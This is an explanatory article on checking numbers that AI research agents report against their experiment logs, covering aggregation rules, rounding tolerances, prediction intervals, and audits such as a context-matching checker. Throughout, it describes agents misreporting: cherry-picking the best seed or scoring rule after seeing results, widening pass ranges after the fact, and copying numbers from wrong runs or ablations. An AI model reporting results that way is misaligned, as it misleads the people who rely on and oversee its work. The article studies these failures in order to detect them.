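On τ-bench, the change of grader also reversed the order of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

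The largest effect, on MLE-Bench, is the least surprising, because beating the median and winning gold are different achievements and a careful reader would want to know which one "pass" meant. The effect on SWE-bench is smaller but more worrying for a metric check, because the wording of a report would probably be the same under both rules. One system had submitted no answer for 50 of the 500 tasks and the other for only 4, so leaving those tasks out raised the first system's score more.

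These effects are not typical in size. Masters and colleagues included only benchmarks that already had at least two public scoring rules, and on the two simplest ones the rule hardly mattered. But the cases do show that the same records can yield several correct scores. If an agent reports a score without its rule, a checker who finds a different number can't tell whether the agent misreported the result or used a different rule.

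Masters and colleagues also examined the code of 50 popular repositories for training and evaluating models. None reported the number of failed, errored or skipped attempts next to the headline score. Most dropped failures without any visible count, and others turned them into ordinary wrong answers. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, solves 40 and crashes on 20. Its success rate is 40% if crashes count as failures and 50% if they are excluded. If the code drops the crashes before it logs the result, the tracker contains only 0.50, and a report of 50% will match. The checker therefore needs to know how the logged value was calculated, as well as how the reported metric was calculated from it.

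*Rollout Cards* proposes publishing the records together with every rule used to score them and a list of what each rule ignored. For an ordinary training run, a short description would often be enough, such as "mean over seeds 1 to 3 of the final validation accuracy, crashed runs included as zero".

### Why the rule and the run should come first

Stating the rule makes a claim checkable, but an agent can still choose the rule that gives the best number. From the three runs, an agent could truthfully report 74.8%, 75.5%, 76.2% or 77.1%. If it looks at all four and then decides to report "the best validation accuracy of run A", the 77.1% will pass every metric check.

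This advantage grows with the number of results to choose from. The three final values have a standard deviation of 0.7 points. If results across seeds are normally distributed with that standard deviation, the best of three will on average be about 0.6 points above the true mean, and the best of ten about 1.1 points above it. An agent that always reports the best of ten seeds can therefore appear to improve a method by about a point without changing it.

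Fixing the run ID and the rule before the results exist removes this choice and is technically easy. A control program can create an MLflow run and pass its ID to the training code, since MLflow's logging calls accept the ID of an existing run. In W&B, the program can choose the ID and set `resume` to "never", which makes the job fail if a run with that ID already exists. The rule can go into the run's settings, but W&B, unlike MLflow, allows later changes to settings, so its users should keep the rule somewhere the agent can't edit.

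Before any code runs, Chen's system, EviBound, requires a contract that specifies the run ID, the metrics and their permitted ranges, and the artifacts. It rejects placeholders such as "TBD", but the contract has no field for the aggregation rule. If a logged metric later falls outside its range, the system sends the task back for "contract refinement". If the agents then widen the range, they are setting the condition after seeing the result.

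A contract for one run also doesn't stop an agent from registering ten runs, each with its own ID and rule, and reporting only the one that went well. Masters and colleagues acknowledge that rollout cards don't prevent selective reporting either. A checker can catch this by comparing the list of registered runs with the runs in the report and asking about any that are missing.

Exploratory research doesn't always fit a plan made in advance, because a metric may turn out to have a bug or a run may crash for reasons unrelated to the method. In such cases an agent can change the rule, as long as it keeps the original on record and reports the result under both rules.

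## How close must the reported and logged values be?

A reported metric should differ from its logged value only by rounding. A reported 76.2% matches a logged value of 0.76184 but not one of 0.755, even though the latter gap is less than a percentage point. The check compares the report with a run that has already finished, so the variation in machine-learning results between runs doesn't justify a wider tolerance.

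### The rounding rule

Rounding a number to *d* decimal places replaces it with the nearest multiple of 10⁻ᵈ. No number is farther from its nearest multiple than half the spacing between them, so correct rounding never changes a value by more than half a unit in the last place. For a reported number *R* with *d* decimal places and a logged value *L* in the same unit, the rule is:

|*L* − *R*| ≤ ½ · 10⁻ᵈ

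A reported value of 76.2% has one decimal place, so the logged value can differ from it by at most 0.05 percentage points. The logged fraction must therefore be between 0.7615 and 0.7625.

A logged value at either end of this range counts as a match. The rounding rule taught in school turns 76.25 into 76.3, but Python's built-in `round` function turns it into 76.2 because it rounds ties to the even digit. A logged 0.7625 therefore matches a reported 76.2 or 76.3.

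The rule also needs a tiny allowance because computers store most decimal fractions inexactly, so a difference of exactly 0.05 can be computed as slightly more. Alfaqeeh and colleagues, whose checker compares papers with result files and text logs, widen the half unit by one part in a billion, which covers the arithmetic error without accepting a wrong digit. When a paper gives a percentage, their checker also compares it with each stored value multiplied by 100, so that 8.04% matches a stored 0.0804.

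The number of decimals in the report determines which logged values match it. "76%" covers 0.755 to 0.765, which includes the final values of both run A and run C. "76.0%" covers only 0.7595 to 0.7605, which includes neither. A program that converts the text to a number before counting its decimals treats the two as the same. For this reason, scrutiny's *GRIM*, the guide to a program that tests published statistics, requires users to enter each mean as text.

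Sometimes the log contains a rounded number too. A training script may print two or three digits to its text log while sending the full value to the tracker. If the text log shows 0.76, the full value is between 0.755 and 0.765. Reports of 76.2% and 75.8% would both fit that range, so the checker should look for the full value before it returns "agreement".

Some code cuts off the extra digits instead of rounding, which turns 0.7629 into 76.2%. The error can then approach a whole unit in the last place. Such a report rightly fails the rule, but the cause is easy to recognize and fix.

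### Differences, means and ratios

Many of the numbers in a report are calculated from other numbers, so rounding errors carry over. Suppose two runs log 0.7624 and 0.7476. An agent could report the difference as 1.5 percentage points if it subtracts before rounding (76.24 − 74.76 = 1.48), or as 1.4 points if it rounds first (76.2 − 74.8 = 1.4), and neither figure would be a misreport.

Subtracting one rounded number from another adds up their largest possible errors. Two percentages with one decimal place can each be off by 0.05 points, so their difference can be off by 0.1 points. For a ratio, the relative errors approximately add up. The table shows these errors for the three example runs when only their final accuracies remain, as percentages with one decimal place.

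| Derived number | Value | Range that the rounded inputs allow |
|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy of A, B and C | 75.5% | 75.45% to 75.55% |
| A's lead over B | 1.4 points | 1.3 to 1.5 points |
| A's relative gain in accuracy over B | 1.9% | 1.7% to 2.0% |
| A's relative cut in the error rate compared with B | 5.6% | 5.2% to 5.9% |

The ranges are much wider when the inputs have few digits. If a report gives two losses as 0.02 and 0.01, their ratio appears to be 2, but the ratio of the unrounded losses could be anywhere from 1 to 5.

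A checker with access to the tracker can mostly avoid this problem. It can calculate the derived number from the full logged values, round it once and compare it with the reported number. If the two don't match, it can repeat the calculation from the rounded inputs printed in the report. Accepting a match with either result is stricter than a blanket allowance of 0.1 points, and still allows both legitimate ways of calculating the number.

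Some small discrepancies come from different formulas rather than rounding. The standard deviation of the three final accuracies is 0.7 points if the code divides by *n* − 1, and 0.6 if it divides by *n*, as the numerical library NumPy does by default. A tolerance of 0.1 points would hide this discrepancy. It is better to treat the formula as part of the aggregation rule and require the report to state it.

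### What a 1% tolerance lets through

A relative tolerance of 1% would accept some numbers copied from the wrong run. Around 0.762, it accepts everything from 0.7544 to 0.7696, a range about fifteen times as wide as rounding allows. That range includes run C's final value of 0.755 and the values from two earlier epochs of run A.

The effect of a relative tolerance also depends on how the agent expresses the result. Suppose a model has an accuracy of 99.0%, which is an error rate of 1.0%. A 1% relative tolerance on the accuracy accepts values from 98.01% to 99.99%, which correspond to error rates from 0.01% to 1.99%. The same tolerance on the error rate accepts only 0.99% to 1.01%, a range 99 times narrower.

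A ready-made comparison function such as NumPy's `isclose` can absorb floating-point error after the checker has applied the rounding rule, but it can't replace that rule. By default, `isclose` allows a relative difference of one in 100,000 plus an absolute difference of one in 100 million. That is too strict for a rounded report, because it would reject 0.762 against a logged 0.76218. It is also too loose for very small numbers, because it treats any two positive values below one in 100 million as equal, even *p*-values that differ by a factor of a thousand.

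### Why a rerun needs a much wider limit

A suitable limit for a rerun is a prediction interval, the range in which one new run should fall with a given probability. For *n* earlier runs with mean *x̄* and standard deviation *s*, it is:

*x̄* ± *t* · *s* · √(1 + 1/*n*)

The 1 under the square root represents the new run's own variation, and the 1/*n* represents the uncertainty about the true mean. The factor *t* comes from Student's *t*-distribution and accounts for the uncertainty in estimating the spread from only a few runs. For a 95% interval from three runs, *t* is 4.30.

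The final accuracies 0.762, 0.748 and 0.755 have a mean of 0.755 and a standard deviation of 0.007, so the interval is 0.755 ± 4.30 × 0.007 × 1.155, or about 0.720 to 0.790. Most of this width is due to the small number of runs. Ten runs with the same mean and standard deviation would give 0.738 to 0.772. The formula assumes that results are roughly normally distributed and that the new run differs only by chance.

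An interval of seven points is reasonable for a rerun but too wide for comparing a report with a log. Run A has already finished with a final accuracy of 0.762, so random variation can't explain a report of 78.5%, yet 0.785 lies within the interval. The next table applies three limits to a report of 76.2% for run A. The example contains the correct logged value and six others, which come from run A's first four epochs and the final values of runs B and C.

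| Limit | Accepted values | Other logged values accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Half a unit in the last place | 0.7615 to 0.7625 | 0 of 6 |
| 1% relative tolerance | 0.7544 to 0.7696 | 3 of 6 |
| 95% prediction interval | 0.720 to 0.790 | 6 of 6 |

With the prediction interval, the check couldn't detect any mix-up of epochs or runs in this experiment. Applying the rounding rule to a rerun would be just as bad, because someone whose rerun ended at 75.5% would accuse an honest agent of misreporting its 76.2%.

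### CORE-Bench had to add a rounding rule

*CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) tests whether AI agents can reproduce published results by running a paper's code. The researchers ran the code for each of 90 papers three times by hand and accepted an agent's answer if it fell within the 95% prediction interval of those runs. A prediction interval is the right kind of limit here because the agent's answers are compared with the output of separate runs, not with tracker logs.

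But only 17 of the benchmark's 181 questions have answers that vary from run to run. For the others, the three runs agree, so the standard deviation is zero and the interval is a single point. An agent could therefore fail for giving one digit more or fewer than the reference answer.

Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, read agents' logs on the 45 hardest tasks and found grading errors in seven. The errors included cases where the accepted interval didn't allow for rounding or floating-point differences, and others where a question had more than one correct answer. In one case, the accuracy appeared unrounded in a text file and rounded in a figure. The agent gave the number from the file but was graded against the one in the figure.

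The current version, CORE-Bench v1.1, widens the interval at both ends by NumPy's default tolerance and accepts an unrounded answer where the reference is rounded. For six questions, the grader now accepts several answers. One of these questions asks for a *p*-value, but the paper's code produces the same three *p*-values on every run, so the problem was the question's wording, which no numerical tolerance could have fixed.

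Rounding now causes few failures. Nadgir and colleagues classified 56 failures on the new version and attributed two to precision or rounding and 18 to a wrong metric or calculation.

The same team also ran an experiment in which people reproduced results from 20 papers, with or without an AI agent. Participants first rounded the reproduced value to the paper's number of decimals and compared it with the paper's value, allowing a difference of about two parts in 100 billion for floating-point error. They ran the code twice more and calculated a prediction interval only if the values differed. This order saves time, since values that match need no extra runs or statistics.

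However, the instructions mistakenly ask whether the *reproduced* value lies within the interval. A 95% prediction interval calculated from that value and two others always contains it, so the test should be whether the paper's value lies within the interval.

### MLPerf uses several limits for different purposes

MLPerf Training is an industry benchmark that measures how quickly computer systems can train a model to a set quality. It had reached version 6.0 by June 2026, according to *CORRECTION* (2026), a press release from MLCommons, which runs the benchmark. The limits described here come from earlier versions and may have changed since.

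MLPerf participants submit text logs in a prescribed format, and the submission rules, in a version from around 2024, require a verification script to check and stamp them. MLPerf's software also includes a program that summarizes results from the submission folder, which leaves less room for copying errors. When a program takes the score directly from the log, the comparison only needs to allow for rounding.

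A separate test compares a submission's training progress with reference runs. Dell Technologies' *mlperf training introduction* explains that this test is meant to catch submissions that reach the target quality after less training than the reference. Unusually fast convergence can be a sign that a submission has departed from the prescribed training procedure. The limit is one-sided, so slow convergence is not a violation.

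*Llama3.1-8B converges faster than the RCPs*, a GitHub post by the user psyhtest, describes a submission that failed a check against reference convergence points (RCPs). Twenty reference runs of a language model had reached the target after an average of 215,040 units of training. The output labels these units "epochs", but they are presumably training samples. The checker set the minimum at 206,333, and the submission failed because its average, 180,576, was 12.5% below that.

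Three of the twenty reference runs needed only 196,608 units, which is also below the minimum. Single runs can fall below it because the minimum applies to the average of several runs, and averages vary less. Someone could easily misuse the minimum by applying it to one run.

The failure didn't prove that the submission had broken a rule, either. The proposed remedies were to slow the training or have NVIDIA supply new reference points. The program that applies the limit can also be faulty. A bug report on MLCommons' code describes an error that leaves bad reference points in place, causing the checker to unfairly reject or rescale some submissions.

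To account for ordinary variation in training time, MLPerf participants run each benchmark a set number of times, drop the fastest and slowest runs, and average the rest. MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* puts the remaining variation at very roughly 2.5% for imaging benchmarks and 5% for the others. These percentages describe how much a repeated measurement might differ, so they are a poor reason to accept a 5% gap between a training time in a press release and the one in the log.

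### statcheck and GRIM work without any log

For years, psychologists have checked reported numbers without access to the underlying data. A program called statcheck recalculates *p*-values from the test statistics printed next to them. Alfaqeeh and colleagues recount that when researchers ran it on about 250,000 *p*-values, about half the papers contained an inconsistency.

Any such recalculation has to allow for rounding in its inputs. If a paper reports a test statistic of *z* = 1.96, for example, the unrounded value could be anywhere from 1.955 to 1.965. The two-sided *p*-value could then be anywhere from 0.0506 down to 0.0494, so the result could fall on either side of the usual 0.05 cutoff.

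Brown and Heathers (2016) introduced the GRIM test, which uses rounding in a cleverer way. The mean of *N* whole numbers must be a whole number divided by *N*. If 43 people answer on a whole-number scale, a total of 226 gives a mean of 5.26 and a total of 227 gives 5.28, so a reported mean of 5.27 is impossible. When the exact mean falls halfway between two rounded values, the R package scrutiny accepts either one by default.

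Accuracy is the mean of per-example scores, which are 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong. On a test set of 500 examples, accuracy moves in steps of 0.2 percentage points, so 94.2% and 94.4% are possible but 94.3% is not. Someone who knows only the size of the test set could reject a reported 94.3% without seeing a log.

The test rules out fewer values as the set grows. For a set of *N* examples, the share of one-decimal percentages that are impossible is (1,000 − *N*) / 1,000, which is half for 500 examples and zero from 1,000 upwards. Averaging over seeds has the same effect, because three runs on 500 examples amount to 1,500 answers, enough to make every one-decimal percentage possible.

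The GRIM test can also raise false alarms. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience*, a commentary from July 2026, lists continuous scales, composite scores, ambiguous sample sizes and unclear rounding among the situations where the test is misleading. In machine learning, some evaluation code also calculates the accuracy of each batch of examples and then averages the batches equally, even if the last one is smaller. The result need not be a multiple of 1/*N*, so an accuracy that seems impossible may only be the result of this averaging.

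### Results near a pass mark

A tolerance is how far the reported value may differ from the logged one, whereas an acceptance threshold is how good the result must be. For example, MLPerf required an image classifier to reach 75.90% accuracy. EviBound's range checks are also acceptance thresholds.

The checker should use the rounding rule to compare the report with the log, then compare the unrounded logged value with the task's threshold. Applying the tolerance to the second comparison would lower the threshold and let runs that fall just short of it pass. Suppose a task requires an accuracy of at least 76% and Run C ended at 0.755. That rounds to 76%, so a report of "76%" passes the metric check, but the run missed the threshold by half a percentage point.

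A margin that is sensible for an accuracy requirement can be far too loose for checking a reported value against a log. MLPerf's inference benchmark, which measures how fast a system runs a trained model, includes categories that require accuracy to reach 99% or 99.9% of a target. If the target is 76.2%, an accuracy of 75.5% meets the 99% requirement. Losing that much accuracy is reasonable if the system becomes much faster, but reporting 75.5% when the log has 76.2% is still inaccurate.

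Random variation matters near a pass mark, but widening the tolerance is the wrong way to handle it. Run A meets the 76% requirement with 76.2%, but judging by the three example runs, only about 30% of new runs would pass. If the requirement is meant to describe the method rather than one lucky run, it should apply to the mean over several seeds. The mean here is 75.5%, so the method fails.

### Choosing the limit

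A wider limit causes fewer false alarms but more misses. However, when the log holds the full value and the report rounds it correctly, a limit of half a unit in the last reported digit already accepts every correct report, so a wider limit only adds misses.

The trade-off arises when correct results are reported sloppily. *FabScore*'s estimate implies that about 25 of every 1,000 reported numbers contradict the record. Suppose another 20 are correct except that the code truncated them instead of rounding. Almost half of the alarms would then be about formatting, and resolving those at ten minutes each would take more than three hours.

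Allowing a difference of one unit in the last reported digit would remove these alarms. For run A, the accepted range would be 0.761 to 0.763, which still excludes the other six logged values. A 1% tolerance would also remove the alarms, but three wrong values would then pass. A good compromise is to label gaps between half a unit and one unit separately, for example as "rounding error", and have a program insert the correct digits. Larger gaps count as contradictions.

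How much a missed error matters depends on how people use the number. It matters a lot in a research loop like Safdar and Saadeldin's, where even a half-point error can decide whether the agent keeps a change. The tolerance should therefore be well below the smallest difference that would change a decision. If the report's rounding is coarser than the tolerance, the report needs more decimals.

MLPerf's rules similarly set different thresholds for violations before and after publication. Before publication, the review committee may waive a problem that changes performance by less than 2% if the participant fixes it next time. After publication, the rules allow objections when fixing a violation would reduce performance by more than 5%. A plausible reason for the higher threshold is that corrections are more disruptive once people have started to use the results.

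### Why the limit should come before the result

Someone who sees the mismatch before setting a tolerance can usually find a tolerance that excuses it. If an agent reports run A's final accuracy as 77.1% when the log has 76.2%, the relative error is 1.2%. A checker who wanted the report to pass could think it reasonable to set a limit of 2% or to attribute the difference to normal variation between seeds.

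The number of decimals also has to be fixed, because otherwise the agent chooses how to round, and writing "76%" instead of "76.2%" makes the accepted range ten times as wide. A task specification can require one or two decimals for every headline metric. Alfaqeeh and colleagues evaluate only numbers with at least two significant digits, since shorter ones match too many unrelated values by coincidence.

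A limit set in advance can still be corrected if the change is disclosed. Alfaqeeh and colleagues set the main thresholds of their checker before anyone labeled a claim. During labeling, they noticed the checker was treating the agent's own rendered paper as evidence, so they corrected this, disclosed the change and then tested the checker on new submissions. CORE-Bench's graders also changed their rules after seeing answers, but they published the changes and gave the benchmark a new version number.

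MLPerf's rules require reference points twelve weeks before submissions, but in the Llama case people were proposing new ones after a submission had already failed the test. The old reference may well have been too slow. But if a failed result passes under a new limit, readers also need to see that it failed under the old one and why the limit changed.

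## Is it enough that the number appears somewhere in the logs?

Finding the reported number somewhere in the logs is not enough. An experiment can log thousands of values, so an invented number may match one of them by chance. A real number can also belong to a different run, metric or model from the one in the report.

### How often an invented number matches by chance

A three-decimal number matches any logged value within a range 0.001 wide. If a log holds *n* values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the probability that an invented number with *d* decimals matches at least one of them is:

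1 − (1 − 10⁻ᵈ)ⁿ

| Logged values searched | Two decimals | Three decimals | Four decimals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| 20 | 18% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 200 | 87% | 18% | 2% |
| 2,000 | Over 99.9% | 86% | 18% |

The 94.3% accuracy in the running example is 0.943 as a fraction, which has three decimal places. An invented number with three decimal places has a 0.5% chance of matching one of run A's five values, but an 86% chance of matching at least one value in a project with 2,000.

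Logged values usually cluster, which makes plausible invented numbers harder to catch. If all 2,000 values lay between 0.7 and 0.8, an invented 0.783 would almost certainly match one of them, while an invented 0.943 would not.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues took 1,351 numbers from agent-written papers and shifted each by seven units in its last digit, so that 0.4583 became 0.4590. Of these deliberately wrong values, 87.4% still matched a number somewhere in the same agent's result files or text logs.

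### Most unsupported numbers exist in the files

The same team hand-labeled 256 numbers from 18 of the submissions to *Into the Unknown*. For each number, the annotators saw the sentence or table cell it came from and the three best-matching entries in the agent's files. They could also open other files.

| Label | Meaning | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Traceable | An entry gives this value for the quantity in the paper | 158 |
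| Wrong source | The value occurs only for a different experiment, metric, run, dataset or statistic | 47 |
| Not found | No entry in the available files supports the value | 6 |
| Not a claim | The number is a setting, or the software extracted it wrongly | 45 |

Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 (89%) were misattributed. The share is 81% after weighting to correct for the sample, which deliberately included many numbers that the team's automatic checker had accepted. The other six were "not found". Some of these came from earlier literature, and an agent can also calculate a value while writing and never save it, so a "not found" number is not necessarily invented.

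The misattributed numbers fall into six patterns:

| Pattern | In the paper | In the files |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong statistic | An error of 0.045 for the proposed method | The standard deviation of a different run, 0.0453 |
| Wrong model | A fidelity (closeness to a target quantum state) of 0.9992 for the proposed method | The baseline's fidelity |
| Wrong aggregation | A mean relative error over three seeds | One seed's value, or the absolute error |
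| Wrong condition | An error of 0.144 for a control experiment | The error of a different experimental arm, 0.1437 |
| Unrelated line | A 1.57-fold increase in quantum operations | A timer reading of 1.57 seconds |
| Setting | A result of 0.1000 | A value in a training configuration |

Most of these look like mistakes by agents that ran real experiments and then mixed up the results, but the counts alone don't establish that, because the "wrong source" label also covers chance matches. If agents had invented all 53 numbers and 87.4% of them matched something in the files by chance, there would be about 46 matches, almost exactly the number the team found.

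The log lines where the numbers appeared are stronger evidence. An agent could easily copy a baseline's score into the wrong row, but it is much less likely to have copied a timer reading, so the timer's match with the 1.57 is probably a coincidence and the number's real origin is unknown. Alfaqeeh and colleagues say matches with unrelated lines occurred in "a few cases", but they don't count the cases in each pattern.

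Two members of the research team labeled the numbers without seeing the checker's verdicts. They agreed on 93.8% of the 48 numbers that both labeled. This slightly overstates their agreement, because the first annotator had revised four labels after an AI-assisted review of whether they followed the written rules, and all four revisions matched the second annotator's choice. When the first annotator relabeled 20 earlier numbers, only 75% of the labels stayed the same, and every change was toward "wrong source". The sample may therefore contain more than 47 misattributions.

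### The same error in other studies

In a separate audit, *ScientistOne* recomputed the scores in 12 papers by the research system AI Scientist-v2, and seven papers failed the check. In four of the seven, the language model that wrote the paper had taken a score from an ablation experiment instead of from the run whose code the system submitted. One paper reported 25.39, a number in the system's ablation summary file, but the submitted run had scored 22.79. In another, the reported score was 4.7% too low, so the mix-ups did not always favor the system.

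In *NumTrace*, Zhu, White and colleagues (2026) found the same problem when they asked three AI agents 540 questions about company filings. One question asked how many shares of a video game company an investment group held. GPT-6 Astra answered 256, which appears in a filing as the holding of one firm in the group. The whole group held 2,854,645 shares.

Depending on the agent, 68% to 82% of failing claims gave the wrong meaning to a number that had been copied or calculated correctly. This category is broad and includes correct arithmetic on the wrong inputs. Without those cases, the range is 54% to 72%. An expert review suggested that about 20% of the automatic scorer's failing verdicts on a number's meaning were wrong.

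### How a checker can test the source

To catch misattributions, Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that compares the words around a reported number with the words around each matching value in the files. It uses no language model and works as follows:

1. It extracts numbers from the paper's source text and skips integers, which are mostly counts and years. The context of a number is the surrounding 160 characters, or the row label, column header and caption if the number is in a table.
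2. It collects values from result files and text logs. The paper itself, the code and the agent's notes don't count as evidence. The context of a value is its file path plus its key, column header or log line.
3. It finds every value that rounds to the reported number.
4. It scores how well the context of each match fits the context of the claim.
5. It repeats the scoring for ten nearby "decoy" values.
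6. It certifies the number if the best match scores at least 0.12 and beats every decoy. Otherwise it returns "unattributed", or "untraced" if it found no match.

The score in step 4 depends on how many words the two contexts share. If *C* is the set of content words around the claim and *E* the set around the logged value, then:

score = |*C* ∩ *E*| / (√|*C* ∪ *E*| · √|*C*|)

The score is the number of shared words divided by a number that grows with the length of the contexts, so that a long, generic context doesn't match everything. Suppose a sentence has 15 content words and a log entry has five. One shared word gives a score of 0.06, and two give 0.12, which is just enough for a match. If the sentence has 20 content words, two shared words give only 0.09.

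The decoys are two, four, six, eight and ten units above and below the last reported digit. For 0.4583, they range from 0.4573 to 0.4593. If wrong values nearby match the context equally well, the real number's match is weak evidence. The program calculates:

*p* = (1 + number of decoys that score at least as high) / 11

A number that beats all ten decoys has a *p* of 1/11, or 0.09. A single tie raises it to 0.18, so a number must beat every decoy to meet the limit of 0.1.

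Two examples show how this differs from a plain search. One paper reported that half-chain entropy rose to 0.8749 bits. Two values in the files matched, and the better match was 0.87487, stored under the key `half_chain_entropy_bits`. It scored 0.38 and no decoy scored as high, so the checker certified the number. The annotators also considered it traceable.

Another paper reported a result of 0.1000 for an encoder, a component that compresses sensor data. It matched 24 log entries, so a plain search would have accepted it. But the best match was a configuration setting with a score of 0.11, and the checker returned "unattributed". The annotators labeled the number "wrong source".

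The second example nearly went wrong. A slightly shorter sentence could have raised the score above 0.12, and the decoys would probably not have helped, because people choose round settings such as 0.1 far more often than 0.0998 or 0.1002.

The program ignores "bulk" data, such as a CSV file with more than 200 rows, because a paper's summary statistics rarely come from a raw data dump. That rule would have to change for an experiment tracker, where a run's final accuracy may be the last of several thousand values in its metric history.

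### What the checker catches and what it misses

The next table shows how each part of the checker performed on the 211 labeled numbers that were real claims. The last column uses the deliberately wrong values described earlier.

| Rule | Traceable numbers accepted (of 158) | Unsupported numbers accepted (of 53) | Deliberately wrong values accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The value appears anywhere | 158 | 50 | 87.4% |
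| The value appears outside bulk data | 158 | 48 | 71.7% |
| Its context scores at least 0.12 | 95 | 8 | 18.9% |
| It beats all ten decoys | 104 | 16 | 3.8% |
| Score and decoys together | 78 | 7 | 1.3% |

A plain search accepted 95% of the unsupported numbers in the papers the team used for development and 87% of those in a later, held-out set. Only 47 numbers were misattributed, so the 50 that the search accepted must include at least three of the six that had no source at all.

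The full checker certified 85 numbers, of which 78 (92%) were traceable. The team had set its thresholds in advance, so the labels could not have influenced them. On the held-out papers alone, 27 of 29 certified numbers were traceable.

Most of the reduction in misattribution comes from the context score, and adding the decoys removed only one more error in the labeled sample. The decoys help more with invented numbers, where they reduced false acceptances from 18.9% to 1.3%.

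They also help show whether the 47 "wrong source" numbers were mostly chance matches. Of the 46 unsupported numbers that the checker rejected, nine (20%) beat all ten decoys and failed only on the score, compared with 2.5% of the deliberately wrong values. So at least some of the unsupported numbers fit a related result better than an invented number usually would.

To be this precise, the checker misses about two-thirds of the traceable numbers. At the rates in the held-out papers, it would certify about 23 of every 100 reported results, including one that is unsupported. Of the remaining 77, about 44 would be traceable and 33 would not, so treating every uncertified number as an error would be wrong more often than right.

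These rates imply that about a third of the reported results lack support, far more than the 2.5% of claims in *FabScore* that contradict a stored record. But the held-out set has only 60 real claims from eight papers. The standards also differ, since a number can lack a source without contradicting the log. *FabScore* could not settle 28.8% of its claims, and some of those may also lack a source.

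The team examined 37 traceable numbers that the checker had missed. In 13 cases, the checker found the right entry but scored it just below the cutoff, typically because the sentence contained several numbers and many unrelated words. In six, the files held a dense grid of similar results, so decoys matched equally well. In the other 18, a different entry scored higher, often a log line or an entry with a generic key. Descriptive names in the result files would have prevented some of these misses.

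Two versions with looser thresholds found 51% and 55% of the traceable numbers in the held-out papers, up from 34%. But their precision fell from 95% to 88% and 89%, and they accepted three to seven times as many deliberately wrong values.

### A script or a language model?

A language model can recognize paraphrases and abbreviations, so it should find more of the traceable numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues tested this by giving Claude Opus 5.5 the labeling guide, context and three candidate entries that the human annotators had seen. It accepted 95% of the traceable numbers, but also 19 of the 47 misattributed ones, whereas the checker accepted seven unsupported numbers in total.

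The two work better together. The comparison below covers the 129 labeled numbers that the team had not used for tuning.

| Verdict | Numbers | Traceable |
|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 52 | 51 |
| Only the checker accepts | 5 | 0 |
| Only the language model accepts | 50 | 40 |
| Neither accepts | 22 | 3 |

Requiring the model's agreement removed five of the checker's six errors without losing any traceable numbers. A rejection by the checker alone is weak evidence that a number is unsupported, but 19 of the 22 numbers that both rejected (the last row) were unsupported, so a human reviewer with limited time should start with those. The sample over-represents numbers that the checker certified, so an ordinary paper would have a smaller share of its numbers in the first two rows.

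Replacing the word overlap with a smaller language model that measures similarity of meaning made the checker worse. At a setting meant to give the same precision, it found 21% of the traceable numbers, compared with 54% for the original. Result files use keys such as `rel_l2_std`, where the last three letters mark the value as a standard deviation rather than a mean. A general measure of similarity in meaning tends to miss such distinctions.

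Language models also tend to be too accepting when they verify mathematical answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on such verifiers, cites a test in which a language model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. One exception, a specialized model, accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones.

Adding more language models may not help much. According to the same review, nine leading models made such similar errors that together they gave only about as much information as two independent judges. A script that compares words is likely to make different mistakes from a model, which may be why using the two together works so well.

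Scripts need testing too, since one bug can wrongly fail hundreds of reported numbers. Zhu and colleagues reviewed the failures that their scoring program had assigned to Claude Opus 5.5 and found 18 kinds of scoring error. Fixing these raised the share of the agent's numbers that passed the test of meaning from 70.8% to 93.8%, although its answers had not changed.

### The case of Claude Opus 5.5

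Alfaqeeh and colleagues also ran the checker on 99 of the benchmark's 135 submissions, which contain 14,577 numbers. On average, it certified 76% of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers and 63% in GPT-5.6 Sol's. For each of the other seven agents, it certified between 8% and 17%.

Claude Opus 5.5 was in the low group, at 14%, even though the benchmark's official judge had rated its integrity about as highly as GPT-5.6 Sol's. A plain search would have found almost nothing wrong, because 99% of its numbers appeared somewhere in its files.

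One possible explanation is that Claude Opus 5.5 correctly reported the few headline numbers that the judge checked, while its other numbers were harder to trace. The team read 14 of its uncertified numbers and found that some were traceable but were in sentences with many other numbers. The agent had calculated others while writing and had not saved them.

The first kind is a weakness of the checker, not the agent, and may explain much of the gap. The team argues that the checker works equally well for different agents because it certified 50% of the numbers labeled traceable for GPT-5.6 Sol and 49% for the other agents combined. But that comparison doesn't include a separate rate for Claude Opus 5.5.

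It is also hard to reconcile with the results for GPT-6 Astra. A checker that finds a third of traceable numbers could not certify 76% of an agent's numbers unless it worked much better on that agent's papers. At 92% precision, it must have found roughly 70% of GPT-6 Astra's traceable numbers. So some of the difference between agents comes from how closely the wording of their papers resembles the keys in their files. Alfaqeeh and colleagues treat their explanation of the Claude Opus 5.5 case as a hypothesis, and testing it would take a larger hand-labeled sample of that agent's numbers.

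The evidence on misattribution in experiment records also comes mainly from one benchmark, *Into the Unknown*, whose 15 problems came from only ten scientists. The checker failed to process 33 submissions, nearly all because their files were too large or took too long to search. Long training runs can produce files like these, so the mix of errors may differ in large machine-learning experiments.

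### What a run ID would change

Much of the checker's work is guessing which result a sentence describes. If the report gives the run ID, the metric and the aggregation rule, a program can look up the value directly. Chance matches then become very rare, because the program compares the reported number with one or a few logged values instead of thousands.

Some research systems already narrow the search. *AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes one that keeps a list of every value its experiments produced, including means, standard deviations and the results of individual seeds. After the agent writes a paper, a program looks up each number only among the values for the same experimental condition. If a condition has 20 evenly spread values, an invented three-decimal number has a 2% chance of matching one of them, compared with 86% for a list of 2,000.

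The narrower search also catches a baseline's score placed in the proposed method's row, if the program identifies the condition correctly. It could still miss a standard deviation reported as a mean, because each condition's list contains both.

The system in *ScientistOne* goes further and attaches a log line number to each numerical claim as it writes. A program then compares the number in the sentence with the number on that line. Of 639 claims in 15 papers, 627 passed. Most of the 12 failures were false alarms, such as "80GB" in the name of a graphics processor, and two to four were real mismatches.

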